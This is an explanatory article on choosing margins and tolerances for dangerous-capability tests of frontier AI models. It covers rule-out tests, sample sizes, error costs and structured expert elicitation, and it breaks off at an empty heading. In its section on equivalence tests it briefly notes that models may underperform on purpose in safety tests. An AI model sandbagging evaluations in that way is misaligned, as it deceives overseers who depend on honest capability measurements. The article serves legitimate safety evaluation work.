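# Asking experts how large a difference matters when setting tolerances for dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

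## What a margin of practical significance is and where it enters a capability test

A margin of practical significance, or margin for short (Δ in formulas), is the smallest difference in a test result that would matter in practice. Testers set it before they know the result. Medical researchers have used such margins for decades, mostly to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the established one. Developers and governments now need them when they test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, for abilities that could help somebody cause mass harm. They act when a result is high enough, but records of harm done with AI are too scarce to show how high that should be. The number therefore usually comes from experts, in the best cases through expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from people who know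 the field.

### Thresholds, baselines and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published policies and lists such thresholds in nine of them, most stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI commits to releasing such a model only with strong safeguards, and to halting development at the next level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. This wording may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on its way. Google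 DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a threshold of this sort "requires precise quantification" of the word "meaningfully", and a margin is a large part of that quantification.

The baseline is the success rate or the risk without the AI model, but developers define "without" differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Other policies compare a new model with the models already on the market. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as a choice between a fixed historical standard and marginal risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise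 intolerable risks. If five successive models each gain 8 points on the last, the total gain is 40 points, even though no single step exceeds a margin of 10.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the tools they already had, expressed as a difference or a ratio. The choice affects the margin. If one model raises novices' success from 1% to 5%, the difference is only 4 percentage points but the ratio is 5. If another raises it from 40% to 60%, the difference is 20 points but the ratio is 1.5. A margin of 10 points would let the first model through and stop the second, while a margin of "twice as good" would do the opposite. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds with the existing tools alone, and they treat that as a warning sign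 in itself because the model has made a harmful task possible for people who could not do it at all.

A margin of practical significance is how large a difference must be to matter, and it applies wherever a rule compares two results. An uplift study compares the results of people with and without the model. Google compares new versions of a model with the last version it fully assessed, to check for "material increases in performance" that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, so that a warning comes before a model reaches it. The tolerance is how far a result may rise, or how near it may come to a threshold, before the rule requires action. Whoever writes the rule needs to know the margin before choosing a tolerance.

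### Statistical and practical significance

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and practically significant when it is large enough to change what someone should do. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) gives the example of a drug that cuts deaths from a condition by 0.1%. A trial might establish that effect beyond doubt, but nobody would market the drug.

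The size of a test affects the statistical significance of a difference but not its practical significance. Suppose two models each attempt 50,000 tasks and solve 40% and 41% of them. The gap is more than three times its standard error (the typical amount by which an estimate strays through chance), so it is highly statistically significant, even though it is only one percentage point. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials and noted that at this scale an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant.

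Small tests are the greater worry for safety. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a change of wording moved one coding model's results by 27.6 points, but the test could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the data could neither show an effect of that size nor rule it out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of harmful behaviour. It considers two models, one that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and another that does so for 0.5%. A test using HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 hostile prompts, would detect the difference less than one time in five. A result of "no significant difference" on such a test is poor reassurance, because the models may be alike or the test may only have been too small to tell them apart.

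A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. This is easily confused with the margin, and Shim uses "minimum detectable effect" to mean the smallest effect that anyone cares about. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a calculation in which collecting more answers per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The extra answers did not change the models or the damage that a given difference could do. A margin has to come from knowledge of that damage, which data about the test cannot supply.

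One remedy is to require both statistical and practical significance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of an unreleased Amazon model. They had 527 people with little training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Uplift counted as material only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that people revised with the model's help. Only the radiological plans met this test. The 10% minimum keeps trivial differences from counting as material. But requiring statistical significance makes the model more likely to be cleared when a comparison is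 noisy, and with 35 to 49 people in each group, the comparisons were bound to be fairly noisy.

### The rule-out test

Testers can turn the burden of proof around. In a rule-out test they try to show that a model lies below a capability threshold, or that it has not risen by as much as the margin. The model passes only if

d + z × SE < Δ

where d is the estimated difference, SE its standard error, and z a constant that fixes the level of confidence (1.645 for 95% on one side). The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound, roughly the largest true difference that the data still leave open.

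An ordinary test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no difference and rejects it only on strong evidence. An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the difference is at least the margin, Δ. As Koobs and Koning (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, this keeps the chance of wrongly declaring a large effect negligible below a chosen error rate α, commonly 5%. Because the test starts by assuming the model is dangerous, a developer that collects too little data fails to clear its model.

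OpenAI reasoned in this way in August 2026, though without a formula. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The August announcement gave no margin or upper bound, so an outsider could not work out what result would have cleared Astra.

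In an invented example, an old model already judged safe solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks (40%), and a new one solves 88 (44%). The estimated difference is 4 points, with a standard error of the square root of 0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.44 × 0.56/200, or about 4.9 points. The upper bound is therefore 4 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 12 points. The new model passes if experts have said that a rise of less than 15 points would not matter, but fails if they have said 10. An ordinary significance test would give a non-significant result in either case, because 4 points is less than one standard error from zero.

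That calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, as if each model had faced a different 200 tasks. Usually both face the same tasks, and then a paired comparison is better, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't show which is stronger, so *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) counts only the rest as the effective sample. Suppose the new model solves 16 tasks that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved. The scores are still 40% and 44%, but the standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the upper bound to about 8, so the model passes at a margin of 10 as well. Testers should therefore choose the method of analysis in advance, along with the margin.

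The rule-out test is closely related to medicine's non-inferiority test, which checks only whether a change for the worse is smaller than the margin. In a drug trial, a change for the worse is a loss of effectiveness, whereas in a dangerous-capability test it is a gain in capability. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) notes that with a margin of zero this becomes an ordinary test of superiority. In AI, a zero margin would require a developer to prove each new model weaker than the last, so a rule that permits any progress needs a margin above zero.

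An equivalence test is the two-sided version of a rule-out test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the procedure, which is to declare Δ first and then check that the whole confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. If the new model had solved only 24% of the tasks, it would have passed a rule-out test easily but failed an equivalence test with a 15-point margin, because its score would have differed too much in the harmless direction. Testing the upper side is enough for most safety decisions, but an unexplained fall of that size is worth investigating, since models can underperform on purpose in safety tests.

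Koobs and Koning would rather drop the fixed margin. They argue that researchers can rarely justify one, and that it is more useful to report the upper bound ("at most 12 points") and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports its results this way. Koobs and Koning acknowledge, however, that a fixed margin suits a decision maker whose loss depends only on which side of Δ the truth lies. A capability rule comes close to this case because its requirements take effect at a threshold. Publishing the bound as well has no downside and lets readers apply their own margin. Someone still has to decide whether 12 points is too many, and a developer that first considers this after seeing the result, with a release date approaching, is likely to find a margin of 15 reasonable. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want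 thresholds agreed while the test is still being designed, because a dispute at that stage does far less harm than one over a finished result.

### What a small margin costs

The number of tasks that each model must attempt, with separate tasks for each, is approximately

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (Δ − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates and δ is the true difference that the tester expects. The constant zα is set by the risk of clearing a dangerous model (1.645 for 5%), and zβ by the risk of failing a harmless one (0.842 for 20%). If both models solve 40% of tasks, δ is zero, and a margin of 10 points takes about 297 tasks per model, while a margin of 5 points takes about 1,190. Halving Δ quadruples the sample because the formula squares it. A real but tolerable improvement also raises the number of tasks needed. If the new model is truly 4 points better,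 a 10-point margin leaves 6 points of room, and the test needs about 835 tasks per model.

The same calculation applies to ordinary tests, with the difference to be detected replacing Δ − δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, it gives 3,679 prompts per model, the figure reported in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Extra prompts cost little, but in an uplift study n is the number of people, and Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 to end up with 527 across four kinds of weapon. It is therefore tempting to start from the sample one can afford and call the resulting Δ the difference that matters.

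### The unequal costs of the two errors

A capability test can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the first mistake is worse, since it may let a malicious user cause a catastrophe, and that researchers should therefore reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. An ordinary test often has as much as a 20% chance of missing a real effect. They want that chance to be at most 5% for the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and suggest a fivefold uplift as an example. Lowering the chance from 20% to 5% takes about two thirds more participants in a two-sided test at the 5% level. They also advise against strict corrections for multiple comparisons, which can hide a real risk. Gupta and colleagues did apply a strict correction, the Bonferroni, which makes false alarms less likely but missed dangers more likely.

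A rule-out test applies the stricter error rate to the more serious mistake, because α is the risk of clearing a model whose true difference is as large as Δ. A cautious tester can lower α further, from 5% to 1%. This raises z to 2.326 and the upper bound in the invented example (with separate tasks) from 12 to 15.5 points, so the new model fails even at the generous margin of 15. The sample needed for a 10-point margin grows from 297 to about 482 tasks.

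How strict a test should be depends on how much worse it is to overlook a danger than to add an unnecessary safeguard. If overlooking a danger is 99 times as bad, the safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 100. Few people would put the ratio that low for a biological attack, but false alarms also do harm, and a small test produces many of them. With 200 tasks, a margin of 10 points and α at 5%, a new model exactly as able as the old one would still fail about a third of the time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that conservative bounds can push developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict test can erode the trust that evaluations will need when a real danger appears. A larger test reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, which a stricter α on the same data cannot do.

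### Two questions inside one number

Deciding how large a difference matters takes two judgements. The first is how much likelier a real attack becomes if, for example, novices with the model succeed 10 percentage points more often. A biologist or a security specialist can answer this with a conditional forecast, an estimate of the risk assuming a stated test result has occurred. The second is how much added risk is acceptable. Expertise in viruses or computer networks gives nobody special authority on this, and who should decide it is a political matter. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related distinction between thresholds that mark when a capability could enable extreme harm and thresholds that determine whether a developer may still deploy the model once safeguards are in place.

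Suppose experts judge that each extra point on the hacking tasks adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a serious attack, and that a government will accept an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. The margin is then 0.2/0.02, or 10 points. Real relationships will rarely be linear, since a model may gain many points before it can perform the one step that had kept attackers from succeeding. An expert who thinks the effect is twice as strong would set the margin at 5 points for the same government limit, and the developer would then need four times as many tasks to show that its model is within that margin.

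## Protocols for drawing a number from experts

The 10-point margin in the last example depended on the experts' estimate of how much risk each extra point adds, which nobody can look up. Many analysts simply ask a colleague who knows the field, but more careful procedures exist. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt at a standard to a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, which found large differences between experts and raised the question of how to combine their answers. Today's protocols vary mainly in how they handle such differences. A facilitator can lead the experts to a common answer through discussion, or an analyst can keep their answers separate and combine them with a formula.

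### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the experts the same questions, collects their answers and returns a summary without names. The experts, who never meet, then revise their answers, usually over a few rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from swaying the others by reputation, and it makes changing one's mind less embarrassing.

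Experts' answers can converge without getting better. Suppose five experts put a margin at 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 points, see that the median is 10, and reply with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 15 in the next round. The group looks more certain, but its members have learned only what the others think. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that improvement between rounds depends on feedback that includes the experts' reasons. Even with reasons, experts who cannot talk to each other may never notice that they have read the question differently. For example, the expert who answered 40 may have had a much less skilled attacker in mind than the others did.

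The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Researchers developed it in response to Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and have since used it in conservation and political forecasting and, more recently, with cyber security experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each participant first studies the questions alone, and may consult anyone except the other participants. For each quantity, they privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the range contains the true value. The facilitator shows everyone the answers under codenames, picks out contrasting ones and asks what could make the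 true value high or low. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these, so the experts do not have to agree.

Since one expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 90%, the analyst first converts the ranges to a common level, often 80%. With best guess B, lowest value L, stated confidence C and common level S, the new lower limit is

B − (B − L) × S/C

and the upper limit follows in the same way. An expert who gives a range of 4 to 20 points, a best guess of 10 and a confidence of 60% ends up with a range of 2 to about 23. Participants often ask why they must state a confidence level that the analyst then changes. The answer is that, in an earlier experiment, people who had to choose their own level were less overconfident.

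Hemming and colleagues illustrate the value of discussion with a question about crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average best guess fell from 10.16 in the first round to 0.32 after discussion, and the true figure was 0.14. But only three experts changed their answers, and all but one had already given 0.50 or less in the first round. The discussion corrected one extreme answer. Taking the median would also have removed that answer's effect, but discussion can show whether the expert who gave it made a mistake or knew something the others did not.

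### SHELF and the agreed distribution

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates and software meant to let even an untrained facilitator run a competent session. The experts start with individual judgements, as in IDEA, but finish with a single probability distribution that they all accept.

Jurek, Baltazar and colleagues (2021), in *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, used SHELF to find what amounts to a margin, the smallest clinically relevant improvement on the CARS-2 autism symptom scale. Five specialists read a dossier of published evidence, took a training course and met for a day in March 2020, two of them by video.

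The group had the most trouble defining the quantity. The smallest worthwhile improvement varies between patients and between clinicians, so they settled on an average over both. The facilitator also had to make clear that he wanted the smallest change they would need to see, not the change they expected from any treatment. An AI expert asked how large a gain would matter could easily make the same mistake and give the gain she expects from the next model.

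Each specialist then wrote down plausible limits, a median, and two values that divided the range into three equally likely parts. They discussed these values and then had to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole debate. This is easier than agreeing with each other, because such an observer would give some weight to every opinion. Their first joint judgements included a one-in-three chance that the answer was 3.5 points or less. When they saw the resulting curve, they thought it gave too much weight to very low values and cut that chance to one in five. They accepted a normal distribution with a mean of 4.03 points and a standard deviation of 0.664.

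A distribution lets whoever writes the rule decide how cautious to be. Jurek and colleagues suggested 4 points, or 4.5 for a cautious regulator, because they put the chance that the true value was below 4.5 at 70% (their distribution gives about 76%). For a dangerous capability, caution calls for a smaller margin, because that makes a rule-out test harder to pass. A cautious tester using the same distribution might choose 3.5, which leaves about a 21% chance that the true value is smaller.

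Any agreed answer may depend on who was in the group and who facilitated it. Jurek and colleagues point out that a shy or junior expert may give way to a confident one. They are somewhat reassured by an earlier trial that arrived at 4.07 points by a statistical method, but the experts' dossier included that trial, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

### Cooke's classical model

Starting in the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a different approach called the classical model. Analysts test experts on questions from their field and give more weight to the experts who do well. The analysts know the answers to these calibration questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

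An expert usually answers each question with her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range from her 5th to her 95th percentile. Colson and Cooke calculate that, on ten questions, such a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more times with probability 0.07, four or more times with probability 0.01, and five or more times with probability 0.002.

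The full calibration score also takes account of where inside the range the true values fall. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. As Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the analyst calculates

2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

where M is the number of questions, p the expected share in each interval and s the observed share. If the expert is well calibrated, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed, so 1 is perfect and a score near 0 means that bad luck is not a believable excuse.

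A second score, for information, measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat one. It is needed because anybody can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges. Here are three invented experts who have each answered ten calibration questions, with information scores also invented:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
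|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Chloe | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |

For Ben the sum is 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444), or about 15. A well-calibrated expert would reach a sum that large about twice in a thousand attempts, so Ben falls below the cut-off, set here at 0.05, and gets no weight. His narrow ranges earn him the best information score, but that cannot make up for missing the truth six times in ten. In practice the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best-scoring combination. Chloe's ranges contained every answer but were too wide to be of much use.

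Now suppose the experts estimate the probability that serious cyber attacks will rise by more than a tenth if a model reaches a certain test score. Ana says 20%, Chloe 60% and Ben 90%. The combined estimate is 57% with equal weights and 30% with Cooke's weights.

Real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe nine experts who estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. Their scores on 13 calibration questions ranged from a few billionths to 0.45, and two experts received all the weight. The combination using these weights scored 0.93, while one that weighted all nine experts equally scored 0.04. Both combinations gave similar medians for the damage, but the ranges from equal weighting were on average 34% wider.

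The results depend heavily on the calibration questions, which should come from the experts' own field. Experts are no better than other people at general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, and success on those does not predict success in their field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions on the same subject whose answers will appear shortly after the session, for example in an official report. They want at least 15 questions, compared with the 8 to 10 used in earlier practice. They also warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In one of their examples, an expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 only because four of her medians are exactly right, which puts too many true values in one interval.

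### The Angoff method

Educational testers have long had to decide what score is good enough, and many use a method that William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service described in 1971. Judges picture a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each item on the test, they estimate the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that the borderline candidate would get on average, and the mean of these sums becomes the passing score. With three judges and five items it might look like this:

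| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 3.10 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.05 |

The passing score is 3.05, so a candidate needs four correct answers. On a 100-item test with the same average estimate, the passing score would be 61.

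The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between a person's score on one occasion and their average over many. It equals the standard deviation of all candidates' scores times the square root of one minus the test's reliability. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, it is 4 points. If the passing score is 61, a candidate whose true level is exactly 61 will pass about half the time. If the examiners raise the passing score by one standard error to 65, that candidate will pass only about 16% of the time, and if they lower it to 57, about 84%. A medical board that worries more about passing incompetent doctors than about failing competent ones would raise it.

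The method carries over fairly directly to capability thresholds. A panel could picture a model barely able to give a novice meaningful help and estimate its chance of solving each task in a test. The sum of these estimates would be the threshold, and lowering it by one standard error would make a dangerous model less likely to score below it. The gap between the current model's score and the threshold shows how much room is left, which helps in setting a tolerance.

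Judges are not good at these estimates. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 classroom teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each item of a district science test. The teachers were not very accurate about the class as a whole, and they were worse on the borderline pupils, the group that matters for the Angoff method. A panel that has to imagine a borderline model has less information than these teachers, who knew their pupils.

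Random errors matter less than consistent ones, because many of them cancel in the sum. If a judge's estimates are typically off by 0.2 in either direction, independently for each item, the total over 100 items is off by only about 2 points. But if every estimate is off by 0.05 in the same direction, the total is off by 5. Organisers often try to correct such mistakes by showing judges how real candidates performed. In 2009, Brian Clauser and colleagues tested this with judges for a medical licensing examination, secretly altering the data for some items. The judges changed their estimates substantially whether or not the data were genuine. So performance data may improve the passing score, but they may also replace the panel's own judgement.

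### Wording a question about a margin

No protocol can rescue a vague question. "How much improvement in hacking ability would worry you?" leaves the expert to decide who is attacking whom, over what period and with what safeguards in place. A better version might read:

> Model A is on public sale and solves 40 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test. The developer plans to release a new model for one year from 1 January, with the same safeguards and at the same price. You know only that it solves more of the same tasks than Model A. (1) What is the smallest number of additional tasks that could plausibly lead you to change your recommendation from "release as planned" to "add safeguards first"? (2) What is the largest number you could plausibly accept before changing it? (3) What is your best guess of the number at which you would be undecided between the two? (4) What are your reasons, and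 what evidence would move your answer up or down?

The fixed scenario makes it more likely that experts who disagree are disagreeing about the same thing. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to specify the time, place and units, and to have at least two outside specialists check a draft for ambiguity. The third question, an indifference question, ties the answer to a decision, which is easier to think about than the meaning of a word such as "meaningful". The range comes before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100. Written reasons let the other experts challenge an answer, and they can reveal that someone has misread the scenario.

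An indifference answer still mixes a forecast of harm with an opinion about how much harm is acceptable. Hemming and colleagues would keep value judgements out of an elicitation, which is a good reason to ask for a conditional forecast as well. Frequencies are usually clearer than bare probabilities, so the organiser might ask in how many of 10,000 such years the new model would lead to an additional serious attack if it solved 5, 10 or 20 more tasks. Suppose an expert would change her recommendation at 12 additional tasks, and her forecasts imply that 12 tasks add 0.24 percentage points to the yearly risk, so she is willing to accept that much. A government that accepts only 0.2 points can keep her forecast and apply its own limit, which gives a margin of 10 tasks.

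Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how certain the expert is that the event will happen, and how certain that it will not. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side is known to have a star, but as many as four could. Likewise, an expert who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence that it is unlikely, or almost no evidence either way. In the second case, it may be worth paying for more research before setting a margin.

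### What makes the answers better or worse

Most experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies that used the classical model, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. On ten questions, very wide ranges lower the score only a little, as Chloe's score shows, so most of the low scores must come from ranges that were too narrow or lay to one side of the truth. If an expert says the margin is "between 8 and 12 points", the facilitator should ask what would have to be true for it to be 3 or 30.

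Reputation is little help in finding the experts who perform well. In the research that Colson and Cooke review, experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. A record on similar questions is the best guide, which is one reason some AI studies recruit practised forecasters as well as domain experts. When no record exists, asking a group is safer. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that the pooled answer almost always beat the individual ones, and that a round of discussion improved both. A panel need not be large, since most of the gain comes from the first 6 to 12 people.

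Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, is harder to avoid when the subject is a test result. In their guide to IDEA, Hemming and colleagues warn that experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures in the background material, and they recommend withholding it until everyone has given a first estimate. For a capability test, that would mean asking experts for the margin before showing them the new model's score or a developer's proposed margin.

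The order of questions can matter for the same reason. An expert who has just considered a gain of 50 points may find 10 trivial, so it is better to vary the order between experts. The guide sets a limit of 15 to 20 questions for a day of face-to-face work, and Hanea and Nane suggest mixing the calibration questions with the others so that tiredness does not affect only one kind. Sessions by email or video are cheaper, but Colson and Cooke mention that experts in a set of remote panels for the World Health Organization did worse than those in the mostly face-to-face studies, though they are not sure that distance was the cause.

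Asking experts for a range helps even when the user wants only a single number. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging the medians was 1.46 times the error from combining the full distributions with equal weights.

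Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is a related mistake. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a confident answer that both consider wrong. Combining their distributions preserves both possibilities. IDEA normally averages the ends because this is simple and participants understand it, though Hemming and colleagues acknowledge evidence that averaging performs poorly. This could be a serious flaw when setting a margin, because experts who disagree that sharply probably have different attacks in mind, and a margin halfway between their answers would suit neither attack.

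Much of this advice is sensible but not firmly established. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* compared the existing guidelines and found that they lacked empirical evidence for almost every methodological choice.

### Performance weights or equal weights

The field's longest-running dispute is whether experts who score better should get more weight. Critics of the classical model argue that substantive expertise is too hard to measure for weighting to help much. A difference between two experts on ten questions may come from luck, a bad day or the choice of questions. With equal weights, nobody has to write calibration questions or explain to an expert why their answers got zero weight. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that one such critique had made no use of the extensive performance data already publicly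 available.

Those data seem to rule out pure luck. In their 2019 paper, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts, each with a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If only luck separated the real experts, their average calibration should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than their colleagues, at least across the questions of a single session.

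It is less clear whether weighting improves the combined answer. The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers calculate the weights from about 80% of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. In their 2020 paper, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. The advantage of performance weights was small except in panels whose best expert was very well calibrated, where it was much larger. Cooke invented the method and so has an interest in its success, although he has published the data for others to check.

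Narrower ranges are valuable when a decision depends on them, but false precision in a safety margin could be harmful. If a panel's best expert scores well on at least 15 relevant questions, performance weights are probably worth the effort. Equal weights look safer when there are fewer questions or when everyone on the panel scores badly, and Hanea and Nane also favour them in the second case. An AI security panel could find calibration questions in incident reports or vulnerability counts due within a few months. These would test its members' forecasts of attacks, though experts who predict common attacks well may not do as well with rare and catastrophic ones. No calibration question can test an expert's view of how much risk is acceptable, because no later event will show that 0.2 percentage points was the right limit.

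## Clinical trials: asking doctors for the smallest difference that matters

Medical researchers have been asking people to set margins for longer than anyone else, and they can often check afterwards how good the answers were. Their basic concept is the minimal clinically important difference. Cook, Hislop and colleagues (2015), in *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome*, quote a common definition of this as the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify a change of treatment if side effects and cost were no obstacle. An example is the 4 points that Jurek and colleagues' specialists arrived at for the autism scale.

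Most studies of the smallest difference that matters look at change within a single patient, whereas a trial compares the averages of two groups. Suppose patients notice an improvement in pain only when it reaches 10 points. A new drug that beats the old one by 5 points on average may have given half the patients an extra 10 points of improvement, which they would notice, and the rest none. An average gain among novices who use an AI model can likewise combine large gains for some with none for others.

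### Seven ways to choose the difference

Anyone planning a trial has to choose a target difference, the difference that the trial should be large enough to detect. A British project called DELTA set out to collect methods for choosing one. Hislop, Adewuyi and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, found 777 relevant studies and sorted their methods into seven families. Many studies used more than one.

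| Method | Where the number comes from | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A change that patients or doctors already recognise as important | 447 |
| Distribution | The amount of noise in the measurement | 324 |
| Standardised effect size | A conventional fraction of the standard deviation, such as 0.5 for a "medium" effect | 166 |
| Opinion-seeking | The views of doctors, patients or others | 80 |
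| Review of the evidence | Earlier studies | 27 |
| Health economic | The benefit that would justify the cost | 13 |
| Pilot study | A small trial run | 6 |

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), the project's updated advice, distinguishes an important difference from a realistic one, meaning one the treatment could plausibly produce. A pilot study can help show which differences are realistic, but not which are important. The target difference in a definitive trial should be important to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or health services. Cook and colleagues add that many trialists seem to choose the target for convenience or to fit the budget.

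To find out how large a difference matters, they favour anchors and opinion-seeking. They reject the distribution method, which relies on measurement noise, and treat standardised effect sizes as a last resort. In one study of 28 Norwegian patients with back pain, noise alone could account for a difference of up to 12 units on a questionnaire, but exceeding that noise doesn't make a change of 13 units important. AI testers make the same mistake when they base a margin on a test's minimum detectable effect.

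The health economic method is closest to the calculation that turned a government's risk limit into a margin of 10 points. Hislop and colleagues describe a comparison of surgery and IVF for infertility caused by damaged fallopian tubes. Surgery succeeded in 12% of cases. IVF cost more, so it had to succeed in 27% to match surgery's cost per pregnancy, which made the important difference 15 percentage points. The method works only when someone can put a price on both sides of the comparison.

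### Anchors

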